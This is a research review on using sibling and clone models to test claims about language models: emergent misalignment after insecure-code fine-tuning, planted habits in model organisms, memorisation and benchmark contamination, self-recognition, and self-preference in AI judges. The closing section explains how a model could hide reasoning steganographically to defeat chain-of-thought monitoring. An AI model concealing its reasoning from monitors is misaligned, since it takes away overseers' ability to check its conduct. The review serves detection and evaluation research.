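The insecure Qwen3 clone scored 32.1 points lower than the original. The secure clone scored 11.0 points lower, so about a third of the insecure clone's drop may have come from fine-tuning on code in general. Costa and Vicente also asked the models to play different characters and fill in a questionnaire several times. The measured consistency of their answers fell by 75 per cent on average after insecure training and by 60 per cent after secure training. Without the secure clones for comparison, most of this loss would have looked like an effect of the insecure code.

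Each Qwen3 condition had only one training run, so part of the gap between the secure and insecure clones could be due to chance. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compared the same kinds of training using two random seeds.

The educational clones were a less reliable placebo, because they could pass a standard test and still have some of the misalignment they were supposed to lack. Dubiński and colleagues trained seven educational and seven secure clones of GPT-4.1, and both groups gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual test questions. The researchers then reworded the questions to resemble the educational training data, for example by mentioning materials for a class. The educational clones now gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time, while the secure ones stayed near zero. In GPT-4o, the rate for educational clones was only 0.3 per cent.

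Placebos would also strengthen the self-report tests. If a clone trained on secure code described its own code as insecure as often as a clone trained on insecure code did, training on any code would be enough to explain the answer.

### Traces of narrow training

Researchers often use clones with planted habits, called model organisms, to stand in for models that pick up habits in ordinary training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that planted habits can be unusually easy to detect in such clones' activations. They gave the original and the clone 10,000 passages unrelated to the habit and averaged the difference between the two models' activations on the first five tokens. They translated this difference into words, and also added it to the clone's activations to exaggerate its effect on the clone's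 writing.

The results showed what the clone had trained on, even though the passages were unrelated to it. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "Culinary". An AI investigator that had these results and could send the models five prompts identified the general subject of training for 91 per cent of 33 clones. An investigator that could only question the models identified it for 39 per cent, even with 50 prompts. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace of this kind.

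Minder and colleagues think the clones overfit to something that all their training examples have in common. Adding unrelated text to the training data made the traces much weaker. When the amount of unrelated text equaled the amount of original data, every investigator's average score stayed below the level that counts as identifying the general subject. But the extra text also weakened some of the false beliefs, which may partly explain why the traces faded.

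In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) adjusted the training until clones showed each habit about equally often. They made eight comparisons using models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Adding an equal amount of unrelated data made the habit substantially harder to identify in two cases, easier in two and about the same in four. The training method mattered more. Building a habit into the model's original post-training data often made it harder to find than adding it afterwards. Changing the order of the data made little difference in a check on one habit.

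Narrow training can also damage a clone's ability to report. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined clones of a small Gemma model that had learned hidden rules for decisions such as whether to buy a car. One had trained to answer only "yes" or "no", and when asked to explain a decision it gave no reason at all. That failure says little about self-knowledge. Retraining with DPO restored much of the clones' general ability. Another remedy is to average the clone with its original:

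new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × clone's weights

With q at 1, the result is the clone, and lower values bring back more of the original's abilities but weaken the habit.

Two clones with equally narrow training share these problems, so the problems don't invalidate a comparison between them, but they do make the results harder to generalise to natural habits. A planted habit may be easier to report because its traces are present even when the model reads unrelated text. Plunkett and colleagues' models also reported preferences that fine-tuning hadn't given them, with correlations of 0.46 and 0.40, but those preferences could reflect common sense that any sibling would share. Blandfort and Pawar found almost no self-advantage among models without planted habits. A more realistic test would use clones that acquire random preferences during ordinary post-training, alongside everything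 else they learn.

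## How does a model that never saw a text show that another memorised it?

Claims about memorisation are easier to test than claims about self-knowledge, because researchers can leave a text out of a sibling's training. Comparing the two models matters because a model may reproduce a training text without having memorised it. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) gives the example of a model that continues "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe". Even if that sentence is in the training data, the model may only have learned that John Doe is a common placeholder name.

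Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested this by retraining. They looked for 50-token passages in the training data that a model would finish word for word when given the first 25 tokens. Their model with 1.6 billion weights finished 151,598 of them. They deleted those passages from the data and trained a new model from scratch, then did the same for models of three other sizes. The new models still finished up to 40 per cent of the deleted passages, often because near-copies had escaped deletion. When the researchers also deleted all text that shared five tokens in a row with any of the passages, the share still finished fell to about 1 per cent, and these were more often simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

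Lesci and colleagues point out that counting every reproduced text as memorised assumes that the model would not have reproduced it without training on it. This assumption is reasonable for a long and unusual text, but not for a short or predictable one.

### IN and OUT models

Counterfactual memorisation replaces this assumption with a measurement. Zhang and colleagues adapted the definition from Vitaly Feldman's work on classification models:

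memorisation of x = expected score on x after training with x − expected score on x after training without x

The score can be any measure of how well a model predicts the text. Zhang and colleagues used the share of tokens the model predicted correctly from the preceding tokens. "Expected" means averaged over the random choices in training and over random selections of the other training texts.

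Models trained on random subsets of the data provide both averages. Those that trained on a given text are its IN models, and the others are its OUT models. In the invented example below, six models each train on a random half of a news collection. The example compares two texts, a stock-market notice that follows a standard template and a report on a village flower show. The scores are percentages of tokens guessed correctly.

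| Model | Stock-market notice | Flower show report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94 (IN) | 38 (OUT) |
| 2 | 91 (IN) | 83 (IN) |
| 3 | 90 (OUT) | 79 (IN) |
| 4 | 92 (OUT) | 33 (OUT) |
| 5 | 94 (IN) | 37 (OUT) |
| 6 | 88 (OUT) | 84 (IN) |
| IN average | 93 | 82 |
| OUT average | 90 | 36 |
| Memorisation | 3 | 46 |

The IN models predict the notice better than the flower show report, so a test without OUT models would have identified the wrong text as memorised.

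Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models for each collection, all with about 112 million weights. In the news collection, an old press release in capital letters scored 65 percentage points for memorisation, a report about a suspended Texas student scored 28, and notices about stock options, written from a template, scored about 4. The hardest texts also had low scores, because even the IN models couldn't learn them. Most texts never scored above 20 points, although the models went through their data 60 times. More passes increased memorisation, and large language models usually make far fewer, so these scores don't carry over to them.

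Among texts with near-copies in the collection, those with more copies had lower scores, with a correlation of −0.39. This follows from the definition of the score, because a text's OUT models can still train on its near-copies. If a text has five near-copies and each model trains on a random quarter of the documents, only about 24 per cent of its OUT models (0.75⁵) will have seen none of them. The score still correctly estimates what that one document added, but to test whether the model memorised the content, researchers have to leave out all the copies together.

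### Using only two models

Zhang and colleagues rejected the most obvious comparison, between two models whose training data differ by a single text, because chance differences between the two runs would obscure the effect and every text would need its own pair of models. In their data, separate groups of models ranked the texts consistently only when each group had about 100 models or more.

Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, found a cheaper compromise. They split a collection at random into two halves and train one model on each half with the same recipe, so every text has one IN model and one OUT model. The score for a text is the average, over the tokens of interest, of

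log probability under the IN model − log probability under the OUT model

The tokens of interest might be a phone number in a student's essay. Anything that can be learned from either half, such as how phone numbers look, raises both models' probabilities for the number and cancels out when the two are compared.

The estimate from a single pair is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over many random splits and training runs. The six models in the table form three such pairs: 1 and 6, 2 and 4, and 3 and 5. Their memorisation scores are 6, −1 and 4 for the stock-market notice (average 3) and 46, 50 and 42 for the flower show report (average 46).

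But any one pair is noisy, as the −1 shows. If a text's score varies between runs with a variance of σ², the difference between two models has a variance of 2σ². The difference between the averages of 100 IN models and 300 OUT models has a variance of σ²/100 + σ²/300 = σ²/75, so its standard error is about a twelfth as large. A pair is therefore better suited to measuring average memorisation across many phone numbers than to deciding whether one number was memorised.

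Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also used each model as the other's reference. This repeats the crossed design with halves of the data in place of targets, so a difference in general skill between the models cancels out.

The method becomes biased when the two models are trained differently. To reduce memorisation, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues penalised one model whenever it gave a token a higher probability than the reference model did. This penalty could shrink the difference between the models without reducing memorisation, so they also used measures that need no reference, such as how highly the model ranked the true phone number among up to 63 false ones. These measures also fell on essays and medical cases.

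### Checkpoints from before and after

Lesci and colleagues' method needs only one training run, provided that its checkpoints and data are available. It is a form of difference-in-differences, which economists use to estimate the effect of a policy by comparing places that adopted it with places that didn't:

memorisation = (trained texts after − trained texts before) − (held-out texts after − held-out texts before)

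Suppose the average log probability of the texts in a batch rises from −5,000 before the model trains on them to −4,900 afterwards, while the average for held-out texts rises from −5,010 to −4,940. The model improved by 100 on the batch and by 70 on texts it never saw, so the estimated memorisation is 30. Comparing only the later values would give 40, because the batch's average was already 10 higher before training.

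The method assumes that without training on the batch, the model would have improved on it as much as on the held-out texts. This could fail if the batch was mostly computer code and the model trained on a lot of other code in the same period. The method also assumes that a text has no effect before the model trains on it. An earlier copy of the text can raise the "before" value and hide memorisation, while the effect of a later copy can look like lasting memorisation of the first copy. Lesci and colleagues used Pythia models trained on data without duplicates to reduce this risk.

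They measured 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 held-out ones at 96 checkpoints. Larger models memorised more and forgot less. The smallest, with 70 million weights, had no lasting memorisation. On average, memorisation levelled off about 25,000 steps after a model trained on a text. By the end of the first pass through the data, memorisation of many groups of texts was no longer detectable, and the model remembered the most recent ones best. The pattern in the model with 410 million weights also predicted the pattern in the one with 12 billion.

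Each of these estimates is an average over a group of texts, so it doesn't show whether the model memorised a particular sequence.

### Inserting texts on purpose

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained matched pairs of models from scratch. The standard model in each pair trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens of web text. The perturbed model trained on the same text with book passages, biographies, chats and test questions inserted. They randomly assigned each extra text to appear between 0 and 256 times. They also deleted 7,540 web documents that matched the extra texts, so that the standard model would be an OUT model, one that had never seen those texts.

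The random assignment allows two comparisons. The first compares the two models on the same text, which removes differences in how predictable texts are. The second compares texts the perturbed model trained on with similar texts it didn't train on, which removes differences between training runs.

The pairs gave three main results:

- The same number of copies led to less memorisation in 500 billion tokens than in 100 billion.
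- Models with 8 billion weights memorised texts from fewer copies than models with 1 billion did.
- When the extra texts appeared only in the first quarter of training, the final model hadn't memorised them. When they appeared only in the last quarter, it memorised more than if they had been spread throughout.

The last result agrees with what Lesci and colleagues found from checkpoints.

The choice of score also mattered. The larger model trained on 100 billion tokens gave significantly higher probabilities to Wikipedia passages it had seen four times than to unseen passages, but it didn't reproduce passages word for word significantly more often until they had appeared 16 times.

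### Has a model seen the test?

Developers use test scores to judge what a model can do, so a model that has trained on the questions may seem more capable than it is. In the Hubble models trained on 100 billion tokens, even one copy of a test question raised accuracy on three common tests. The models mostly didn't improve on other questions from the same tests, and on one test they got worse. On that test, seeing a question in multiple-choice form didn't help them answer it in fill-in-the-blank form either. This suggests they had memorised the questions without learning the skill.

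Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found a different pattern after fine-tuning. They trained clones of Olmo 3, a later model from the Allen Institute for AI, on half the questions from each of several tests, together with worked solutions:

| Test | Training material | Gain on the half used | Gain on the other half |
|---|---|---|---|
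| MuSR (reasoning) | Exact questions | about 20 points | about 20 points |
| MuSR (reasoning) | Rewritten questions | about 20 points | about 20 points |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | Exact questions | 11.5 points | 6.5 points |
| MBPP (programming) | Exact questions | 17 points | 9 points |
| MBPP (programming) | Rewritten questions | 2 points | 7 points |

On MuSR, the contaminated model improved equally on seen and unseen questions, so comparing its scores on the two would have shown no difference. Only comparison with a sibling that hadn't trained on the questions could reveal the gain. Spiesberger and colleagues also trained a clone on texts that resembled the MuSR questions without duplicating them. This placebo barely improved, so similar subject matter wasn't enough to produce the gain.

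They found no general improvement on related tests, but these tests were imperfect controls. For example, Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the one paired with MuSR. The worked solutions may also explain some of the gain, since solutions by a better model increased it. This could be why fine-tuning helped with unseen questions, whereas Hubble's pretraining mostly didn't.

To make the experiment more realistic, the researchers mixed in rewritten questions at about the rate they had found in Olmo 3's training data, 4 in every 10,000 items. The resulting models scored 10 to 11 points higher than their clean siblings on unseen MuSR questions.

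### When the OUT model has seen it too

A comparison underestimates memorisation if the OUT model has also learned from the text. Suppose training on a test raises a model's score by 10 points, but paraphrases of the questions have already raised the OUT model's score by 6. The comparison will then show a gain of only 4.

Removing exact copies doesn't prevent this. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that paraphrases, discussions, fragments of solutions and synthetic data may remain. Spiesberger and colleagues found that Olmo 3's data contained at least one equivalent of every MBPP problem and of 76 per cent of the problems in a harder programming test. No standard filter they tried removed more than 6.5 per cent of the matches. The same data also originally contained exact copies of at least 49.5 per cent of the ZebraLogic test, an error that the developers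 have since fixed.

The effect of training on paraphrases depends on the content. Wei and colleagues found that models trained on reworded biographies could still answer questions about the people. After many rewordings, the larger model sometimes did better than one trained on exact copies when given only a person's name. Such a model would be a poor OUT model for those facts. But the same training on reworded exam questions didn't help models answer the originals.

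A reference model trained on later data than the target can hide memorisation. Its training data may include discussions of the test or text from other models trained on the test, and its extra knowledge can also make the text easier to predict. An earlier reference may predict a news report poorly because its data predates the event. The target could then appear to have memorised the report when it had only learned about the event from other articles. A seed variant trained on the same data, minus the text and its copies, avoids both problems.

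### Membership inference

Membership inference means working out whether a particular text was in a model's training data. The usual measure of success is the AUC, the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen training text higher than a randomly chosen text from outside the training data. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect method.

*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tests a method that uses many reference models. For each text, the method compares the target's prediction error with the errors of models trained on the text (IN models) and models not trained on it (OUT models), to determine which group the target resembles more. The researchers trained over 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion weights. When models were trained for one pass through a typical amount of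 data, the method's AUC stayed below 0.7. Increasing the number of reference models from 128 to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2 per cent, so the remaining errors probably weren't due to having too few reference models.

For many individual texts, a different seed or target model could reverse the method's answer. Hayes and colleagues also examined the 1,000 texts that the method ranked as most likely to have been in the model's training data. The model had trained on 713 of them, but it would have needed about 230,000 attempts to have a 90 per cent chance of reproducing even the easiest. A model can therefore show traces of a text that it would almost never reproduce, and it can also reproduce a text that it never saw.

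Detection is usually less accurate without a reference model. In Hubble's largest perturbed model, tests based only on the model's own probabilities had AUCs of at most 0.58 for texts that appeared once, but close to 1 for texts that appeared 64 times. Some earlier studies reported AUCs of about 0.8 for ordinary models, but they used texts published after training as the examples the model had not seen. Hayes and colleagues explain that such tests can succeed by detecting that these texts are newer. Wang, Li and colleagues found that reference models also helped to detect test questions in fine-tuning data, but that later reinforcement learning made detection harder (*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, 2025).

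### Doing without a reference model

Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh's prior-aware measure needs only the model under test. It splits a text into a beginning p and an ending s, and calculates

P(s after p) / average P(s after other beginnings)

The other beginnings are random samples from the training data. If a model gives "John Doe" a probability of 0.3 after the sentence about the murder and 0.001 on average after the other beginnings, the ratio is 300. If it gives a rare name a probability of 0.3 after one beginning and 0.000001 on average after the others, the ratio is 300,000. A text counts as memorised if both the first probability and the ratio are above chosen thresholds.

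To check the measure against counterfactual memorisation, Tiwari and colleagues chose 50 texts and retrained a small model without each one. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71, so each accounts for about half of the variation in the other. The researchers then applied the new measure to large Llama and OPT models. Between 55 and 90 per cent of the texts that the usual test would have counted as memorised had common endings.

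However, the ratio can't identify every predictable text. A model will almost certainly continue "XI, XII, XIII" with "XIV", which is unlikely after a random beginning, so the ratio is large. But an OUT model would continue the same way. The ratio shows whether an ending is common, while comparison with an OUT model also shows whether it follows from the beginning by a rule that any similar model would learn.

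Researchers don't need a reference model when they already know how well an OUT model could do. In one of Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' experiments, the training data included 20 job applicants' favourite numbers, each a random four-digit number that appeared nowhere else. A model that hadn't seen an applicant's number could guess it only about once in 10,000 tries. With ordinary training texts, a model might guess the wording more often than that without having seen it.

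## Can a model tell its own writing from a sibling's?

A model might pick out its own text in three ways. It might detect that a machine wrote the text, recognize the style of its model family, or recognize features of its own writing that even a sibling's lacks. Tests of self-recognition often can't distinguish these abilities because the comparison texts come from people or unrelated models.

Suppose a model reads one text at a time and claims 90 per cent of its own. If it then has to choose between its own text and another, and guesses whenever it would claim both or neither, its expected score is

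50 + (per cent of its own texts claimed − per cent of the other texts claimed) / 2

In an invented example, three such models each label 90 per cent of their own texts and 2 per cent of texts by people as their own. The first model, which can recognise its own writing, also labels 50 per cent of its sibling's texts and 20 per cent of another family's texts as its own. The second, which can recognise only its family's style, does so for 90 per cent of its sibling's texts and 20 per cent of the other family's. The third, which can recognise neither, does so for 90 per cent of both.

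| What the model can detect | Against a person | Against another family | Against a sibling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine text | 94 | 50 | 50 |
| Its family's style | 94 | 85 | 50 |
| Its own writing | 94 | 85 | 70 |

One model may only detect machine text, another may only know its family's style, and a third may recognize its own writing. All three get the same score on a test against human text. Adding texts from another model family identifies the first, but identifying the second requires texts from a sibling.

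Recent work still uses "self-recognition" for tests that compare a model's writing with human text. *AwarenessBench* (2026) gives a model the first 128 characters of a text, pairs the model's continuation with the human original, and asks which one is the model's. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) trained a simple classifier on a model's activations to distinguish the model's short news summaries from human ones. The classifier's AUC was about 0.99 for Llama 3.1 8B, even when the model didn't see the article. A classifier that detected machine text in general could do equally well.

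### Tests against other models

Interest in the question grew after Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) published *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They gave each model (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2) pairs of news summaries, one its own and one by a person or another model, and asked which it had written. The models had some ability to recognise their own summaries, and fine-tuning made them much better at it. None of the comparison summaries came from a near-identical sibling.

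Tim Davidson and colleagues soon reached a different conclusion using other prompts. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports their finding that models simply chose the answer they considered best.

In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) tested up to 21 models and compared each model's accuracy at recognizing its own text with its Elo score, a rating based on people's votes between pairs of answers. Models were nearly always right when the other text came from a much weaker model, and did worse than chance against stronger ones. But at equal Elo scores, the fitted accuracy was above chance for 21 of 23 model configurations in the main pairwise test. Quality therefore explains part of the result, and knowledge of a family's style could explain the rest. Seed variants usually write about equally well, so using them would remove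 most of the quality clue as well as the family clue.

*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, could recognise their own writing among 1,000 texts of about 100 words and another 1,000 of about 500 words. Each model had written a tenth of the texts, so a model that always denied having written a text would be right 90 per cent of the time. The models averaged 82.1 per cent accuracy on the shorter texts and 72.3 per cent on the longer ones.

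Accuracy below 90 per cent doesn't prove that a model can't recognise its own writing. A hypothetical model that answers "yes" to 90 per cent of its own texts and 20 per cent of the others would be right 81 per cent of the time, because nine-tenths of the texts are by others. The F1 score is more informative here because it combines the share of its own texts that a model identifies with the share of its "yes" answers that are correct. The hypothetical model would have an F1 of 49 per cent, and always answering "yes" would give 18 per cent. None of the ten real models reached an F1 of 30 per cent.

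Some of the failures came from a general tendency not to claim texts. GPT-5, Grok, Qwen and DeepSeek almost never identified a text as their own, while GLM claimed nearly half of all texts. In a second task, the models had to pick the author from a list of all ten models. They were right 10 to 11 per cent of the time, which is about chance. On the longer texts, 97.7 per cent of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although these models had written only 40 per cent of the texts. This task also depends on a model identifying itself by the right name, and in one answer GPT-5 reasoned that GPT-5 hadn't been released yet.

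Choi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, asked models only which model family had written a text. Models were best at identifying their own family on every type of text. But GPT models identified their own family's maths solutions with an F1 of only 0.37. Always answering "GPT" would have scored about 0.36 if each of the nine models tested had written an equal share of the solutions. Siblings also belong to the same family, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model could tell its own writing from a sibling's.

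Models in the same family can write alike enough to explain such results. McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues (2024), in *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints*, found that such models often share slight quirks in how frequently they use certain words and grammatical forms. Their examples include two Llama models with 13 billion and 65 billion weights.

### Lower uncertainty on one's own text

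A model may also react differently to its own writing when nobody asks who wrote it. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured this using entropy, which is the model's uncertainty about the next token:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the probability of each possible next token, and the sum covers all of them. Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability and about 0.69 when two tokens split it equally.

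In one experiment, five chat models from different families answered the same 20 prompts, and then each model read all the answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The design was crossed, so the result can't be due to one model writing text that all five could easily predict. The effect was absent in models with about 2 billion weights and reached 0.1 to 0.4 in those with about 70 billion.

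They also tracked the effect across four checkpoints of OLMo 3 32B. They gave each checkpoint its own answers and those of the five other models, placed in the assistant's turn of a conversation, in the user's turn, or outside any conversation.

| Checkpoint | In the assistant's turn | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Essentially no difference | Essentially no difference |
| After supervised fine-tuning | Lower entropy on its own text | Higher entropy on its own text |
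| After DPO | Lower on its own text | Lower on its own text |
| After reinforcement learning | Larger gap | Larger gap, with the biggest change |

The effect appeared before reinforcement learning, so a model doesn't need to train on its own output to acquire it. But this comparison used sibling checkpoints only to read texts, not to write them. The texts from other models all came from Llama, Qwen, Gemma, DeepSeek and Yi models, so the results don't show whether OLMo would react differently to its own text and a sibling's.

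Each checkpoint read its own answers, so the text changed along with the reader. Post-training might have made OLMo's answers more predictable as well as changing how it read them. Having all four checkpoints read one another's answers would help separate these effects and provide the missing sibling comparison.

Asvin G. and Lindsey's explanation gives a reason to expect a model to respond similarly to its own text and a sibling's. They found that a model internally represents how surprising the latest token was, and that this affects the entropy of its output. A model's own text contains few surprising tokens, and a near-identical sibling's text should too, because the two models predict almost the same tokens.

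### The closest tests with siblings

A later study, *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (Asvin G., 2026), asked the post-trained Llama 3.1 70B whether it had written one-sentence news summaries. The model gave a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 that it had written its own summaries, and about the same probability that it had written those by its base model, a checkpoint sibling. The probability was near zero for human summaries and famous texts.

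The model also failed to recognise some of its own text. When told to write as a pirate, it produced summaries that, as the normal assistant, it later gave only a 0.05 probability of being its own, compared with 0.89 for summaries it wrote as a librarian. It seems to recognise a style that its base model can share and that it can itself abandon. However, there were only about 30 summaries of each kind, and a sentence may be too short to reveal a difference between siblings.

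Experiments on fine-tuned clones have not settled whether a model can tell its own writing from a sibling's. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and two open models on narrow harmful data such as bad medical advice. In all but one case, the clones' ability to pick out their own summaries fell to about chance. But the other summary was always written by Claude rather than a sibling. A clone may fail because it no longer recognises any style as its own, or because it still looks for the original model's style, which its summaries no longer match. Pairing its summaries with the original model's would help to distinguish these explanations.

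A fair test also has to put both texts in the same part of the conversation. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, placed identical text in the assistant's, user's or system's message and asked the model who had written it. Qwen3.8 27B answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 when the text was in the assistant's message and at most 0.07 when it was elsewhere. Seven of 25 models attributed messages to themselves in this way, even if they hadn't written the text. The researchers could remove the effect by editing the activations that marked the message's role. A model like this would probably also attribute a sibling's text to itself if the text appeared in the assistant's message.

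None of these studies asked a model to choose between its own text and a seed variant's. St. Amand and colleagues say they didn't explore the choice between the same model and the same family. A direct test could use the crossed design, showing two siblings the same pairs of texts, one written by each, and asking each sibling which text is its own. If one sibling writes better, both might usually choose its text, so the better writer might be right 65 per cent of the time and the other 35. Those scores average 50 per cent, and only a higher average would suggest self-recognition.

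### Can anyone tell siblings' texts apart?

A model's failure to recognise its own text means little if its siblings' text is indistinguishable from it. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) trained classifiers to identify which model had written a text. With a million training texts per model, the best classifier was right 85 per cent of the time for six unrelated models, against 17 per cent for guessing. For three 1-billion-weight models that differed only in their seeds, it was right 46.1 per cent of the time, against 33.3 per cent for guessing.

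Seed variants therefore leave traces in their writing, but most individual texts are hard to attribute. A score of about 46 per cent could arise if a fifth of the texts contained an unmistakable sign of their author and the rest contained none. In that case, a model that could recognise every sign would choose correctly between its own text and a sibling's only 68 per cent of the time.

A classifier that only counted words picked the right variant out of three 44.5 per cent of the time, so the variants differed mainly in how often they used particular words. Data order affected these frequencies more than starting weights did. The differences faded as training continued from 10 billion to 1 trillion tokens, which suggests that seed variants of large, fully trained models may be harder to tell apart. When copies of the same pretrained model were fine-tuned on the same data in different orders,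 a classifier could still identify the right copy out of three about 40 per cent of the time.

Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, compared less similar relatives. Their main classifier distinguished pairs of Llama models 61 to 72 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. They also made a series of clones by adding the same LoRA adapter to a model at different strengths. The stronger the adapter, the easier the clone was to distinguish from the original. Neighbouring Llama clones were nearly indistinguishable, while some neighbouring Qwen clones were easier to separate. However, the classifier had fewer than 800 texts from each model, and Suzuki and colleagues found that accuracy improves with more training data.

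How easily a model's writing can be identified also depends on the task. Modarres and colleagues tested a classifier on new kinds of prompts, using text from eight unrelated models. It identified which model had written explanations, advice and creative writing 85 to 95 per cent of the time, but only 36 to 39 per cent of the time when the models had rewritten a text or combined sources. Many self-recognition experiments use news summaries, which similarly restrict what a model can write. Open-ended prompts would give siblings more opportunity to differ.

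Researchers who have both siblings' weights can calculate the best possible score for telling the two models' writing apart. If each sibling writes by sampling directly from its probabilities, the best guess is the sibling that gives the text the higher log probability. A model asked whether it wrote a text can't make this comparison because it doesn't have its sibling's probabilities, so it could fall short of the best possible score even with complete access to its own probabilities.

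Using several texts at once would make the test more sensitive. If a model attributed single texts correctly 60 per cent of the time and its errors were independent, a majority vote over 101 texts by the same author would be right about 98 per cent of the time. A null result on large batches would therefore be much more informative than one on single sentences.

### Do AI judges favour their own answers?

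Developers often use language models to judge other models' answers, and a judge that recognised its own answer might favour it. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models better at recognising their own summaries also preferred them more. St. Amand and colleagues tested the connection by training GPT-OSS 20B to claim text by a Qwen model as its own. It then ranked Qwen's answers an average of 1.14 places higher when judging. Training it to recognise its own text raised its ranking of its own answers by up to 0.76 places. Results varied between models, and Llama 3.1 8B moved in the opposite direction in five of seven conditions.

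A judge can also choose its own answer because that answer is better, which isn't bias. Later studies therefore looked at cases where the judge's answer was wrong or worse, but these tend to be questions the judge finds hard, and a judge that can't solve a problem may also be unable to tell a right solution from a wrong one.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. They replaced the judge's inferior answer with an inferior answer to the same question by another model, called a proxy, and kept the competing answer the same. The measure of self-preference was

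probability of choosing its own inferior answer − probability of choosing the proxy's

The proxy's answer has to be about as good as the judge's. Suppose a judge chooses its own wrong answer 45 per cent of the time and a proxy's equally plausible wrong answer 40 per cent of the time, a self-preference of 5 percentage points. If the proxy's answer were obvious nonsense and the judge chose it only 10 per cent of the time, the difference would be 35 points, but it would mostly reflect quality. If the proxy's answer were correct, the judge could choose it more often for that reason, which could hide a real bias.

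Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies with this control, and only 51 per cent of the earlier examples of self-preference remained statistically significant. On average, the judges' difficulty with the questions accounted for 89.6 per cent of the measured effect. On a set of maths problems, Qwen2.5 72B had chosen its own wrong answers 54.1 per cent of the time, still 20 points more often than it chose the proxies'. But in the repeat of Panickssery, Bowman and Feng's summary experiment, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 chose their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less often than the proxies'.

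The proxies matched the judge on whether an answer was inferior, but not necessarily on what made it inferior. A reader commented on the Effective Altruism Forum's page for *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that a judge that works through a question again will often repeat its original mistake, then mark its own answer correct because the two agree. An unrelated proxy's different wrong answer wouldn't match the judge's repeated mistake, so it wouldn't be marked correct for this reason. Roytburg and colleagues also tried using only proxies that had given the same wrong answer as the judge, and got similar but less precise results. Seed variants would be even better proxies, since they share the judge's style and many of its errors.

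*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style from the comparison. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each chose 20 story elements from the same list of 200, and did this 30 times. The same models then rated all the selections on a seven-point scale. Each model's selections followed a recognisable pattern, and a simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection 50.7 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average ratings. The judges' overall preference for their own selections fell to 0.003 points after the researchers adjusted for selection quality and judge strictness, and left out two judges that gave almost everything the same scores.

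The judges gave higher ratings when the prompt described a selection as the judge's own (about 4.9 on average) than when it attributed the selection to another language model (about 4.5). The true source made no significant difference. A judge can therefore favour work labelled as its own without being able to recognise its own work, so a test of self-preference has to hide each selection's source or assign the labels at random.

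## Can a sibling show that a text carries hidden content?

A sibling can show that a text contains something useful that one model can read and another can't. This is good evidence of hidden content if the two models are otherwise equally capable, but the result depends on the researchers' choice of sibling and what they ask about the text.

Steganography means hiding a message in something that looks innocent. In the classic illustration, from a 1984 paper by Gustavus Simmons, two prisoners plan an escape in letters that a warden reads. An obvious cipher would make the warden suspicious, so the letters have to look ordinary.

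Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour. A model could defeat the monitoring by hiding part of its reasoning in ordinary-looking text. It would be both the sender and the receiver of the hidden message, because it reads its own reasoning when it writes the answer.

### Why the usual test fails

The classical test statistically compares a suspicious text with a sample of innocent ones. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* why this doesn't work for a model's reasoning. To collect innocent samples, researchers would already have to know which texts contain nothing hidden, which is what the test is supposed to find out. Another model's reasoning can't serve as the sample, because ordinary reasoning varies a lot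 between models and training methods. Even a perfect sample wouldn't help detect a scheme whose output has exactly the same statistics as innocent text.

Researchers have also asked language models whether a text looks suspicious. This method can miss hidden content that looks normal and flag strange text that is harmless. For example, OpenAI's o3 has used odd words in its reasoning, and it is unclear whether they were harmless or an attempt to encode something.

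### Comparing two readers

Anwar and colleagues instead compare what two models can do with the text. One is the receiver, which may be able to read hidden content, and the other is the sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. Both models do the same task with and without the text. The task must have known right answers, and it can be the problem that the reasoning was about.

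A text's usable information is how much it improves a model's score:

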